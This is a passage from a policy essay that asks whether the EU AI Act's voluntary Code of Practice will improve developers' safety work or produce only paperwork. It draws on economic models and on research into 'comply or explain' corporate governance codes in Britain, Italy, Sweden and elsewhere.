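For newer models, signing can raise or lower q, which is the chance that the AI Office discovers a shortfall multiplied by the chance that it can then establish a breach of the Act that leads to a fine. A developer outside the Code with a 0.5 chance of discovery and a 0.6 chance of a fine after that has a q of 0.30. This is below the threshold of 0.37, so the developer skimps.

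If the developer signs, it promises specific measures, such as appropriately qualified outside testers and a report by the day of release. A missed measure is easy to prove, and the developer loses its simplest defence. If the chance of a fine after discovery rises to 0.9, q becomes 0.45 and the developer does the work.

But signing can also reduce scrutiny, since the AI Office may send signatories fewer requests and accept their reports without checking them. If the chance of discovery falls to 0.2, q is only 0.18 and the developer goes back to box-ticking. Signing therefore improves conduct in this model only if the Office reads what signatories send and checks some of it.

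The Office has strong powers to check on developers. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 lets it demand the same access to a model that the developer's own employees have, including the parameters, the source code and the computers that run the model. The Office can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the Office's testers do, which makes it harder for the company to learn which weaknesses interest them. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information. Companies that build products on a model can also lodge complaints, and they may notice problems that never appear in a report.

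These powers cover signatories and non-signatories equally, so they raise q for everyone if the Office uses them. According to the guidelines, the Commission plans to take into account that the market for outside evaluators is young and that their methods may at first be inconsistent. This is fair to developers that can't find good evaluators, but it makes it harder to punish one that chose a weak evaluator on purpose.

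### Why a code might improve safety work

Economists have mostly explained voluntary commitments as a way for companies to avoid something worse, such as a law. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluting company that negotiate over how much pollution to cut, knowing that legislators may impose a law if the talks fail. If a law would cost the company €100 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the company gains from any agreement that costs it less than €30 million. If the chance rises to 60%, that limit rises to €60 million.

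In their model, a single company and the regulator can always find an agreement that benefits both, but a weak threat of legislation generally produces a weak agreement. A sufficiently likely law can bring the cut up to the level that is best for society, but doesn't always. With several companies, each is tempted to let the others avert the law, so the agreement may never happen. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) found that some companies would still have reason to join while others free-ride, so a voluntary programme can survive without some prominent companies.

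The agreements that companies reach under threat are often hard to enforce. Glachant (2004) models this problem with a polluter that also lobbies the legislature. The voluntary agreement never reaches the social optimum, but in some cases it is more efficient than the law that the lobbied legislature would have passed. It seems sensible to judge the Code, too, against the law that European lawmakers would otherwise have passed. Critics who compare it with an ideal regulation may be assuming a law that those lawmakers would never have adopted.

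AI developers already face a law, so the remaining threat is more exact rules and harsher enforcement. Lawmakers weakened that threat in July 2026 when they removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU. If the threat drives conduct, signatories should do more safety work when stricter rules look likely and less when lawmakers retreat, even if the Code's text stays the same. This would be hard to measure at present because models are also becoming more dangerous, and that alone might lead a developer to add safeguards. It would be more informative if developers kept up their safety work after the political pressure had gone.

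A different argument for codes is that many companies would obey the law if they knew what it required. The OECD (1993) begins its list of sources of non-compliance with "failure of understanding". For such a company, a code lowers r, because the company can be more confident that its work will satisfy the regulator. It may also lower S, because the company no longer has to invent its own method for, say, reporting incidents.

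If confusion was the main problem, the least experienced companies should improve most, with the largest gains on the measures that the Code spells out. They should also work as carefully on measures that are hard to check as on those that are easy to check, because a company that was merely confused has no reason to skimp where it is unlikely to be caught. The cost-minded developer in the model does skimp there, so the quality of hard-to-inspect work, such as testing, is one of the best ways to tell whether confusion or cost was the main problem.

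Codes may also help the people inside a company who already want to do safety work. The head of testing at an AI developer might want four weeks before a release while the head of product wants one. If the company has signed a code, the head of testing can point out that it treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, rather than having to rely on personal judgement. This could influence the decision even if everyone involved thinks a fine is unlikely.

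*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes several ways a code could work without formal penalties. Members can embarrass a poor performer in front of its peers. New values can enter a company's routines and change what its managers want, which is close to the argument about safety staff. Companies can also learn better methods from each other, which helps most where those methods serve the company's own interest. The Code's taskforce could provide some of this if signatories are willing to discuss their failures in front of rivals and the regulator, which is a demanding condition.

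If safety staff gain influence, we would expect them to delay or change some releases, their budgets to grow faster than the number of new models to test, and internal messages to cite the Code in arguments. Outsiders rarely see any of this. Hiring is easier to observe, but a larger safety team may be running better tests or just writing longer reports, so job advertisements alone would be weak evidence of influence.

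### Why a code might produce only paperwork

Companies with weak safety practices may be the keenest to join a programme that protects its members, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. A company with a bad record is more likely to face lawsuits and hostile campaigns, so it gains more from showing that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox describe a code as a potential "smoke screen", because outsiders who can see only who has joined cannot tell good members from bad ones.

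The public would struggle to tell whether a company is using the Code as cover, since the full model reports go only to the AI Office. A careful signatory and a careless one might publish similar summaries, or none. A company with weak safety practices also has an innocent reason to join, because it has the most to learn. So if the developers with the worst records signed first, that would be weak evidence that they wanted cover. One would have to see whether they then closed the gap with other signatories and improved faster than similar developers outside the Code.

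King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, which had no outside inspections and had not expelled any member for falling short. Companies that polluted more than their sector's norm were more likely to be members, and members cut pollution no faster than other companies. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, also found no improvement after correcting for companies choosing whether to join. King and Lenox concluded that a code may need sanctions imposed by informed outsiders. The AI Office could be such an outsider, so the Code should do better than Responsible Care if King and Lenox are right and the Office uses its powers.

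Even with a regulator present, a company may spend money on looking compliant. King and Lenox cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman's finding that more visible organisations were more likely to adopt formal grievance procedures. A company under public scrutiny might adopt one to treat its staff fairly or to appear to, and the procedure looks the same in both cases.

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, makes a similar argument about American law, which in many fields reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it has an "effective" internal compliance structure. Krawiec found little evidence that these structures prevent misconduct and thought they might largely be window-dressing. The law is often incomplete, and much of its meaning emerges only as companies carry it out. Companies and their lawyers help settle that meaning,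 and they have the most to gain from a lenient interpretation. The Code's vaguer words, such as "appropriate" and "healthy", leave signatories plenty of room to interpret them leniently.

In the cost model, a developer can sometimes save money by paying for more convincing reports instead of doing the real work. Suppose q is 0.4. Ordinary box-ticking then costs 5 + 0.4 × 150, or €65 million, and real work costs €60 million, so the developer does the real work. But suppose spending another €8 million on people to write much more convincing reports would cut q to 0.3. Box-ticking would then cost 13 + 0.3 × 150, or €58 million, so the developer would abandon the real work even as its reports became more convincing.

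The quality of signatories' documents is weak evidence about their conduct. If the Code mainly changes how signatories present their safety work, we would expect reports to become longer and more polished while the length of tests, the strength of safeguards and the timing of releases stay much the same. We would also expect new committees to seldom overrule anyone, and spending on lawyers and policy staff to grow faster than spending on testers. Paperwork would grow somewhat even if safety practice improved, because real safety work also needs records, so the test is whether anything else changes with it.

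A code can also lead the best developers to do less on safety. A developer that is unsure what the law requires may do more than necessary as a precaution. If it spends €80 million on safety because it cannot tell whether €60 million is enough, a code that confirms it is lets the developer save €20 million without added legal risk. Legal certainty would then raise standards at the worst developers but lower them at the best. Lenox warned of a related decline, in which companies that feel protected invest less and the industry's idea of best practice falls too.

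The Code's safeguards are more vulnerable to this decline than its tests, because the tests must keep up with the state of the art. The promise to read every measure in light of its purpose offers some protection, but a developer that has met all the listed numbers can argue that it has kept that promise.

If signatories are treating the Code's minimums as maximums, their practice should cluster at its figures. Evaluations would last only about 20 business days, model reports would contain five samples from each test, and updates would arrive every six months however quickly a model's uses were changing. Clustering could also mean that weaker developers had improved to meet the standard, so each signatory's earlier practice matters. It would be more worrying if a developer that used to test for eight weeks tested an equally risky model for only four after signing.

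## How good are companies' explanations when they depart from a code?

A developer that has not signed the Code can answer the AI Office with a gap analysis, and a signatory may replace one of the Code's security protections if it justifies the change. Both arrangements work only if companies explain themselves properly. Listed companies in Britain have had to explain departures from a code for more than thirty years, and researchers have graded thousands of these explanations in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. The results are mostly disappointing, although Swedish companies did well.

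### The Cadbury code

Comply or explain began in 1992 with a code for boards of directors, written by a committee that Sir Adrian Cadbury chaired. The London Stock Exchange and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) had set up the committee amid scandals at companies such as Polly Peck and the bank BCCI. One of its rules was that the same person should not be both chairman and chief executive. Listed companies could depart from any rule if they identified the departure and gave reasons for it. More than fifty countries imitated the code, according to *Applying ‘Comply-or-Explain’* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009).

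The committee wanted a single code that would suit very different companies. A large company can fill separate committees for audit and pay, for instance, but a company with only three outside directors would put the same people on each. Shareholders, not the regulator, therefore decide whether a departure is justified, and if they dislike the reasons they can vote against the board or sell their shares.

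Shareholders can do this only if the explanation lets them tell a sensible departure from a self-serving one. A chief executive might also be the chairman because the previous chairman has just resigned through illness, or because the chief executive dislikes being overruled. If the board writes only that the arrangement is in the company's best interests, shareholders can't tell which reason applies.

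Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, turned this point into a rough test of when flexibility is worth having. The benefit of flexibility over a compulsory rule grows with the number of departures that companies explain well, and the drawback grows with the number they don't explain at all. They compared the two numbers for eight provisions of the UK code. Companies without a senior independent director, a board member other than the chairman to whom people can take concerns, gave a good explanation much more often than they gave no explanation. But companies with too few non-executive directors (those who don't run the business day to day) more often gave no explanation than a good one. Since 98% of companies already had enough non-executive directors in 2004, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues thought that making this rule compulsory would have little downside.

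### How often companies give a real reason

These figures come from the annual reports of 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies on the London exchange, between the end of 1998 and mid-2004. The reports contained 1,576 departures from the eight provisions. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues classified each departure as having no explanation, a general one or a specific one. A specific explanation had to mention verifiable circumstances of the company itself.

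Companies gave no reason for 17% of the departures, although the code required one. For most provisions, only about two in ten departures had an explanation specific to the company, and the rest had a generic explanation or none. The supermarket chain Morrison had no non-executive directors in 2004, and said little more in its report than that its directors were "mindful of the provisions" of the code.

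Even two in ten may be too high, because Faure-Grimaud and colleagues did not judge whether a specific reason made business sense. For example, they counted a 2002 explanation from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline as good. The code recommended notice periods of a year or less for executive directors. GlaxoSmithKline gave them two years, and explained at length that it did so to protect its intellectual property and to compete for executives internationally. The explanation was specific, but a sceptical shareholder might have pointed out that the executives also gained from the longer notice.

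Seidl and colleagues used a different method to study 257 of the largest listed companies in the UK and Germany. They collected 708 departures that the companies reported in statements published in 2006, and built their categories from the texts themselves. Two of the researchers separately coded 50 passages and compared their categories, did the same with another 100, and then separately coded the rest. In the UK, companies gave no reason for just under 15% of departures. For about 9%, they gave an "empty" reason, which looked like an explanation but contained none. For example, the German company CeWe Color wrote that it was departing from a provision because it wanted to keep its existing practice.

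Companies gave no reason, or an empty one, for almost 25% of departures in the UK and almost 50% in Germany. For another 17% in the UK and 8% in Germany, they described what they did instead but didn't explain why.

The two studies, only a few years apart, put the share of poor explanations in the UK at about 80% and 25%, probably mainly because they coded explanations differently. Seidl and colleagues, who found the lower share, counted an explanation as a failure only if it was missing or empty, so they accepted a general objection to the rule even if any company could have made it. They also looked only at the largest companies. Grades for gap analyses would also depend on what counts as a reason, so graders would need to decide that before reading them.

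Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, applied a standard closer to the strict one. They read 646 explanations by FTSE 350 companies and found that 55% were general, inadequate or missing in 2004/5, and 60% in 2011/12. Over the same years, the share of companies that departed from at least one provision fell from 75% to 47%. Reported compliance therefore rose substantially, but the companies that still departed explained themselves no better.

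Results from the rest of Europe vary just as much. Nerantzidis (2015), in *Measuring the quality of the “comply or explain” approach*, found no explanation for about 41% of departures in a sample of 144 Greek listed companies in 2011. Galle (2014), in *‘Comply or explain’ in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK*, analysed 237 annual accounts from 2005 to 2007 and judged the explanations insufficient, even though compliance was high. A company's size and how long its country had had the rule both helped to predict the quality of explanations.

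Sweden has the best result. *More than two decades after the Cadbury Report* (Achtenhagen, Inwinkl and colleagues, 2018) covers the 241 companies listed in Stockholm in 2014. About half departed from the Swedish code, and 71.8% of the explanations were informative. The researchers judged the explanations in light of the Swedish code's own requirements, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

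### Seven characteristics, and one explanation scored

Shrives and Brennan thought scales with two or three categories were too crude, so they judged explanations on seven characteristics, drawn partly from the principles accountants use to judge financial reports.

| Characteristic | Best result | FTSE 350 companies in 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | At the start of the corporate governance report | 63% of companies |
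| Comprehensiveness | The number of the provision beside a tailored explanation | 58% of companies |
| Originality | Wording that the company did not copy | Some phrases from the code, few from other companies (32 explanations, both periods) |
| Length | 100 to 199 words | 25% of explanations |
| Complexity | Easy to read, with few passive verbs | Average reading score of 23, where 60 is standard English |
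| Specificity | Reasons that belong to this company | 40% of explanations |
| Attestation | An auditor checks the statement and reports problems | No auditor raised any |

Shrives and Brennan count length as a sign of quality, though they admit this may look strange. Their reasons are that directors have a motive to say as little as possible about a departure, and that their pilot study found no adequate explanation of under 30 words. They also count passive verbs, because a board that writes "the Code has not been complied with" avoids saying who decided not to comply.

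In 1998 the British company BBA had no senior independent director other than its chairman. It explained that three new non-executive directors had joined within 12 months and that the board needed time to settle before deciding. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues reprinted this as an example of a good explanation.

The explanation is strongest on specificity. It belongs in the top category because it gives a fact about this company, three new directors in a year, that a reader could check against the list of directors. It probably does well on originality too, since another company could hardly copy it unless it also had three new directors.

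The explanation is weaker on comprehensiveness because it describes the departure without giving the provision's number, A.2.1. That puts it in the third of five categories. At 57 words, it is in the fourth of Shrives and Brennan's six length categories, which covers 30 to 59 words.

For complexity, they use the Flesch reading score, which falls as sentences and words get longer. The standard formula is

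206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

BBA's two sentences average 28.5 words, with about 1.63 syllables per word, so the score is about 40 (206.8 − 28.9 − 137.9). This is "difficult" on their scale but much better than the average of 23. Both sentences contain passive verbs, and "it is considered" leaves unclear whose opinion the company was reporting.

The scores for location and attestation depend on the rest of the annual report. The best location would be the start of the governance report. An auditor's approval would probably add little, because the auditors in Shrives and Brennan's sample used almost identical wording for every company and several referred to an outdated version of the code.

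A year later, Reuters departed from the same provision and wrote that its board considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present". The explanation is 26 words long and gives no reason specific to Reuters, so it scores worse than BBA's on length and specificity. But it is clearer about who made the decision, so a single overall mark would hide useful information.

An explanation could score well on all seven characteristics and still omit facts that are important to shareholders. BBA did not explain how it would handle complaints about the chairman in the meantime, or when the board would decide. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) recommends that companies give the background and a convincing rationale, consider the risks and what they are doing about them, state whether and when they intend to comply, and write understandably and persuasively.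 BBA gave the background and a rationale, but did not mention any risks or give a date.

### Why so many explanations are poor

One cause is the law. The German Stock Corporation Act required companies to disclose their departures but not to give reasons. Seidl and colleagues note that only the German code called for reasons. The UK's listing rules did require them, and UK companies gave them more often. *The Swedish Corporate Governance Code* (2024), from the Swedish Corporate Governance Board, requires companies to report each departure, describe their own solution and explain their decision. Having to describe the alternative makes it harder for a company to rely on a standard phrase.

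But a legal duty to explain clearly isn't enough, since UK companies ignored it for about one departure in six. Mauritius adopted an "apply and explain" code, which requires companies to explain how they apply every principle, not only their departures. *Exploring The Quality Of Corporate Governance Disclosure* examines 86 annual reports from 2018 to 2020 using three of Shrives and Brennan's characteristics. The best score for specificity was four times the worst. Only around half of the companies gave explanations principle by principle, and some of the disclosures were merely symbolic.

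Ownership also matters, although the evidence seems contradictory. Seidl and colleagues suggest that many smaller German companies explained little because a family or another dominant shareholder controlled them and preferred privacy. But Shrives and Brennan summarise an earlier study by Hooghiemstra (2012), in which Dutch listed companies with more dispersed ownership scored worse on their explanations from 2005 to 2009. He gave one point for no explanation, two for a generic one and four for one specific to the company.

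Both findings can be true if the effect of a large shareholder depends on who it is. A pension fund with a big stake has reason to read the explanations and enough votes for its complaints to matter. A family that sits on the board already knows why the company departed from the code, and thousands of small shareholders may each leave the reading to others.

Hooghiemstra also found less informative explanations at companies that fewer financial analysts followed. This fits the UK figures, where the share of specific explanations rose from 39% to 51% in the FTSE 100 between 2004/5 and 2011/12, but fell from 47% to 35% among the next 250 companies. Shrives and Brennan suggest that the largest companies received more public attention. These are only correlations, and a company that attracts analysts may also have better lawyers and more staff to write its report.

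Investors' preferences are probably the most important cause of poor explanations, because they affect even companies that have good reasons for departing from a code. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that most companies kept the same type of explanation year after year until they switched to full compliance. Only one company that stopped complying gave a specific reason that wasn't temporary. The researchers concluded that shareholders pressed companies to comply rather than to explain better, and often did so only after poor financial results.

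Investors who ignored the explanations may have earned less. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared companies that complied or gave specific reasons with companies that departed and gave general reasons or none. Shares in the first group returned 5% more a year, and the gap exceeded 12% when the researchers compared companies of similar size and valuation. If many investors had been reading the explanations, their trading should have narrowed this gap. The calculation did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so the real difference may be smaller.

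The FRC now accepts much of this diagnosis. FRC (2026) acknowledges that companies, investors and their advisers have come to view departures with suspicion, so companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better. Its March 2026 guidance also reports that several companies claimed full compliance although they had clearly departed from a provision. A false claim is more harmful than a bad explanation because it gives shareholders no reason to ask questions. Some of the rise in UK compliance may therefore not be real.

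Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, argue for abolishing the UK code, along with comply or explain, partly because expectations of disclosure and compliance have kept growing.

### Findings from 2024 to 2026

The FRC reviews a sample of annual reports each year, and its findings have varied. In 2023 it found unexplained departures and standard wording, as FM magazine's *UK FRC* reported. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) recorded fewer departures, mainly because companies had replaced old contracts whose pension terms broke the code. That drop doesn't show how well the companies still departing from the code explained why. FRC (2025) found that companies were increasingly giving clear explanations that fitted their circumstances.

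The FRC's newest review, *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (12 November 2026), is less encouraging about the quality of explanations. In it, 39 of 100 companies departed from at least one provision, up from 25 the year before. Some explained the risks, what they were doing about them and whether the departure was temporary, but the explanations were inconsistent and still needed to improve. Many reports also described what the board had discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result.

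The FRC, which has an interest in defending a code it maintains, presents the rise in departures as a sign that companies are using the code's flexibility. This may be partly right, since the FRC had urged them to do so eight months earlier. But this was the first review under a new version of the code and the first to assess small companies separately, and small companies departed slightly more often. Some of the increase may therefore come from the new rules and the choice of companies.

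The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and the annual review of the board's performance. Explanations about the chair have long been among the weakest. The March guidance quotes a company whose directors had concluded that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". The provision is about independence, though, and an effective chair can still be too close to the managers.

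### What a good gap analysis would contain

The AI Office can demand better explanations than most shareholders can, because it can ask follow-up questions and seek a fine for misleading answers. But the gap analysis is confidential, so developers have little reason to fear public embarrassment.

Suppose a developer that hasn't signed the Code tested a new model for dangerous abilities for eight business days instead of the 20 the Code suggests. In a weak gap analysis, the developer would write that its testing is robust and suited to the model's risks, which any developer could write about any model.

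A good explanation would begin with a table that lists each of the Code's measures by number and shows whether the developer follows it. Shrives and Brennan proposed a similar table for company reports, with columns for the provision, a summary of it, the reason for the departure, how the company's approach still achieves good governance, and whether the company intends to comply later. Such a table would help make a developer's explanations easier to find and more complete, and it would make any measure the developer had left out much easier to notice.

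To explain why it tested for eight days, the developer would need to give facts about this model and these tests. It might write that it ran the tests automatically around the clock, made as many attempts as its staff would have made in 20 days, and saw no improvement in the model's results after the sixth day. The AI Office could check each of these claims against the test records. If the real reason was a release date, the developer would have trouble producing records that supported the claims.

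By testing for only eight days, the developer created a risk that skilled criminals with several months would find abilities it had missed. The gap analysis should also state what the developer did about this risk, such as keeping a wider safety margin or continuing the tests after release, and whether the next model will get the full 20 days.

Developers may fill the document with the Code's own words, as UK companies did with theirs. Repeating "appropriate" and "state of the art" adds nothing, because these are claims that need evidence. Shrives and Brennan's ideal of 100 to 199 words is better suited to explaining a missing board member than a shortened test, which probably needs several pages of results. The developer could still put the main argument in a paragraph of that length, in plain language, and name the person who approved the shorter test.

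For attestation, the developer could hire an outside evaluator to examine the records. The UK auditors' identical paragraphs suggest that a general statement of approval would be of little use, so the developer should ask a narrow question, such as whether another 12 days would probably have revealed more dangerous abilities, and include the answer even if it is unfavourable.

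## Did corporate governance codes change conduct?

The quality of companies' explanations can't show whether a code works, because a company can explain a departure from the code badly and still be well run, or comply with every provision without its directors changing their behaviour. A few researchers have instead studied what companies did, or what happened to their value, after a code was introduced. The best evidence comes from Britain, where boards that followed the Cadbury code became quicker to dismiss failing chief executives.

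### Chief executives after the Cadbury code

Dahya, McConnell and Travlos (2002), in *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover*, assumed that a good board replaces a chief executive who performs badly. They followed a random sample of 460 industrial companies on the London Stock Exchange from the end of 1988 to 1996. Each year they recorded who ran each company and whether it met Cadbury's two main recommendations, to have at least three outside directors and to separate the posts of chairman and chief executive.

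Of these companies, 150 met both recommendations throughout, 22 never did, and 288 began to do so during the period. Among those 288, outsiders' share of board seats rose from 26% to 47%. One person held both top posts at 39% of them before adoption and at none afterwards. Companies mostly made these changes by enlarging their boards, so few insiders lost their seats.

The table shows how often chief executives then left. For adopters, it compares the four years before each company complied with the four years after, and for the others, 1989–1992 with 1993–1996.

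| Companies | All departures per year | Forced departures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the recommendations (288) | 7.2% → 8.9% | 2.7% → 5.0% |
| Always met them (150) | 5.4% → 5.8% | 3.8% → 3.1% |
| Never met them (22) | 4.6% → 3.4% | 3.3% → 1.1% |

Forced departures of chief executives nearly doubled among adopters, mainly at companies that performed poorly. In the quarter of companies with the worst returns for their industry, adopters' forced departures rose from 5.5% to 10.8% a year. In the quarter with the best returns, no company forced out its chief executive in either period. Further tests traced the increase to the larger share of outside directors, although the statistical evidence for this was only moderate. Separating the two top posts, one of the code's two main recommendations, had no detectable effect on forced departures.

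The 150 companies that always complied make a useful comparison group, because they went through the same recession and recovery. Adopters had performed about as well as their industries in the three years before adoption, and only 18 of their 58 forced departures came in the first year after it. This makes it less likely that companies in trouble adopted the code to placate shareholders and would have dismissed their chief executives anyway.

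The study isolates the effect of outside directors better than the effect of the code. The Cadbury committee published its code in December 1992, and 86 of the 288 adopters already complied by the end of that year, so the code is very unlikely to have caused most of those changes. The definition of a forced departure is also a little circular, since a departure could count as forced if the news reported that the company was doing badly. This matters less because adoption also strengthened the link between poor performance and departures of every kind.

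Other British research is mixed. *Executive turnover in UK firms*, which covers listed companies from 1990 to 1995, also reports faster discipline after Cadbury but no evidence that boards were the reason. Dissanaike examined individual departures at the 500 largest companies and concluded that only about 56% of those that looked forced were really cases of monitoring. By contrast, *Board Composition, Corporate Performance, and the Cadbury Committee Recommendation* (Dahya and McConnell, 2003) found that companies' operating performance improved relative to their peers after they added outside directors to meet the recommendation.

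Together, these studies make it likely that the code changed conduct at many companies by pushing them to appoint people who then behaved differently from insiders.

### Formal and effective compliance in Italy

The Italian evidence is much less encouraging. In *Comply or explain?* (2010), Bianchi, Ciavarella and colleagues, who all worked at Consob, the Italian securities regulator, studied how companies handle deals with their own insiders. If a company buys a building from its main shareholder at twice the market price, for example, the other shareholders lose money. This is a serious risk in Italy, where many listed companies have a controlling shareholder. The Italian code recommended procedures to keep deals with insiders fair.

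Bianchi and colleagues read the 2007 governance reports of all 262 companies on the main Italian market and scored the procedures they described. They found that 85.9% of the companies formally complied with the recommendations, but only 32.6% had put them into practice satisfactorily. The gap was wider at smaller companies and outside the financial sector.

Even the lower figure is based on how companies described their procedures. The researchers scored those descriptions and did not examine any deals, so some companies may have ignored a procedure that scored well. They also did not compare companies' practice before and after the code, so their figures can't show how much it improved practice. The figures do show how far a count of compliant companies can overstate real adoption, and the number of signatories to the AI Code could mislead in the same way.

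The British and Italian results differ partly because the provisions differ. Anyone with a list of directors can check whether a company has three outside directors, but judging a procedure for insider deals takes expertise and access. Cadbury's first recommendation also brought new people into the boardroom, while an Italian company could satisfy its provision, at least formally, by writing a paragraph.

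### Did codes raise the value of companies?

Other researchers have measured results by company value. The largest study, *Board reforms and firm value* (Fauver, Hung and colleagues, 2017), compares board reforms in 41 countries. The draft (Fauver, Hung and colleagues, 2015) covers 32,656 companies between 1990 and 2012. Of the main reforms, 22 were comply-or-explain codes and 19 were binding rules.

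They measured value by Tobin's q, which is roughly what investors think a company is worth divided by the book value of its assets. They used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in q in countries that reformed with the change over the same years in countries that did not. In the draft, q rose by 0.065 after a reform, from an average of 1.65. For a company with book assets of €100 million, that is an extra €6.5 million of value. Profitability also improved.

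In the published paper, the increase was larger after comply-or-explain reforms than after binding rules. This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches, and it seems to favour flexibility. But HKUST (2018), the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers worked, notes that countries generally chose comply-or-explain where reform was more necessary. Companies in those countries may have had more room to improve.

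Some findings also changed between the draft and the published version. In the draft, separating the chairman from the chief executive raised value, and reforms worked mainly in countries with weak legal institutions. In the published paper, separating the posts did not drive the gains, and the effects were similar in civil-law and common-law countries. The detailed results therefore deserve little weight.

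Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022) made a more basic criticism in *How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?*. Countries reformed in different years, so companies in countries that reformed early became part of the comparison group for countries that reformed later. Fauver and colleagues date the main British reform to 1998 and the Italian one to 2006. If the British reform was still adding 1% a year to company values in 2006, and the Italian reform did the same for Italian companies, the comparison would show no effect in Italy, although the reform was working. If the British gains were fading instead, the comparison would exaggerate the Italian gains.

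Baker and colleagues re-examined the board reforms with methods that address this problem and concluded that most of the results were no longer statistically significant, according to Fauver, Li and colleagues' reply to the criticism, *Re-Examining Board Reforms and Firm Value* (2021). Because its main result is disputed, the study is weak evidence that codes raise firm value, and even weaker evidence that they raise it more than rules do.

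A smaller study, *Governance disclosure quality and market valuation of firms in UK and Germany*, scores 120 companies from 2007 to 2011 on an index that rewards both following the code and explaining departures well. Higher scores went with higher market value in the UK. The paper's introduction reports the same for Germany, but its abstract claims the link only for the UK. The researchers used a statistical method intended to allow for the possibility that successful companies govern themselves better. Even so, share prices may rise because investors welcome a clear report, without any change in how the company is run.

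### Does the law behind a code matter?

The Cadbury code was voluntary, but the committee that wrote it warned that legislation would very likely follow if companies ignored it. From June 1993, the London Stock Exchange also required every listed company to state whether it complied and to explain any departure. By 1998, 90% of listed companies met the two main recommendations.

By contrast, the first Dutch code, which the Peters Committee issued in the 1990s, changed neither companies' governance nor its relationship with their value, according to a 2005 study by De Jong and others that Bianchi and colleagues summarise. Investors were sceptical of the code, probably because it lacked enforcement mechanisms. Comparing two countries can't prove that the legal backing made the difference, since Dutch and British companies also differed in other ways. But the contrast does fit the finding that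 companies gave reasons for departures from the code more often in the UK, where the listing rules required them, than in Germany, where only the code required them.

Italy went further and gave its weak provision a legal basis. *Enforcing Rules on Related Party Transactions in Italy* (Bianchi, Milic and Enriques, 2018) describes how lawmakers set the goals in a statute, Consob defined the principles in a regulation, and each company wrote its own procedures. This closely resembles the AI arrangement, in which the AI Act sets duties, the Code spells them out and each developer writes a safety framework. Unlike the Code, though, Consob's regulation was binding.

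Companies could still write their own procedures, and Bianchi, Ciavarella and colleagues (2014), in *Regulation and self-regulation of related party transactions in Italy*, found that these varied widely. Among companies with a controlling shareholder or coalition, procedures were weaker where the controlling stake was less than half of the shares. Abusing control is most tempting in these companies because the controlling shareholder bears less of the loss. Someone who owns 30% of a company and diverts €10 million from it gains €10 million and loses only €3 million as a shareholder. A binding rule that lets companies write their own procedures may therefore produce the weakest procedures in the companies that most need strong ones.

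### Who follows up?

Investors, committees and regulators have monitored these codes. Investors have the most direct interest, and the Italian studies suggest that some of them influence companies' procedures. In the 2010 study, procedures were better where minority shareholders had appointed a director and where institutional investors, especially foreign ones, took part in shareholder meetings. In the 2014 study, companies with a director nominated by institutional investors had stricter procedures, but having more independent directors seemed to make no difference.

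These are correlations, and careful investors may prefer companies that were already well run. But the contrast between the two kinds of director is interesting, because both are supposed to be independent of management and only one kind owes its seats to outside investors.

Large investors don't always do this work. In the UK–Germany study, companies in both countries had lower market values where institutions held large blocks of shares. The researchers suspect that institutions own stakes in too many companies to monitor each one. FRC (2026) found that investors' reports under the Stewardship Code, a separate UK code for investors, were 20% shorter in the first year of the code's new version. Shorter reports don't show whether investors question boards more often.

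In the Netherlands, a monitoring committee reported in 2007 that companies adhered to 95% of the code's provisions. Bianchi and colleagues describe such market-wide monitoring as normally a box-ticking exercise that finds high compliance. The Portuguese and Spanish regulators, which looked more closely, found 58% and nearly 75%. Companies in those countries may really have complied less, but the Italian result suggests that closer inspection explains some of the gap. A committee like the Dutch one can report how many companies claim to comply, but there is little sign that it changes what they do.

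The FRC reads the annual reports of about a hundred companies each year. Its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) shows that the number disclosing at least one departure from the code fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025, then rose to 39 in 2026. Much of the fall came as companies replaced old contracts and brought executives' pension contributions into line with those of the wider workforce. By 2025 only three companies in the sample still had to explain a departure on pensions. Companies did change how they paid executives, but the old contracts would have expired anyway, so the FRC's reviews may have had little to do with it.

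Companies also seem to respond when a new provision has a start date. In 2025 more than half of the sample mentioned Provision 29, an upcoming rule that makes boards more accountable for risk management and internal controls. A year later, according to the FRC, 92 of the 100 companies told investors they were preparing for it. Later reviews will have to assess whether their controls have improved.

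The FRC's method limits how much pressure it can put on companies. It draws a random sample, so a company that explains itself badly one year may not be in the next review, and each year's figures cover different companies. The 2025 review names companies such as Haleon and Foxtons when it reprints good reporting, but paraphrases a weak explanation without naming the company. That spares the company embarrassment, which is one of the few penalties available. The review also found that most companies still gave no insight into what their directors did to promote a good culture. The AI Code is equally vague on this subject.

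None of this research compares companies that a monitor challenged with similar companies it did not challenge, so the evidence for follow-up is indirect. Investors who hold a board seat or vote have the best record, and monitors that only count declarations have the worst.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

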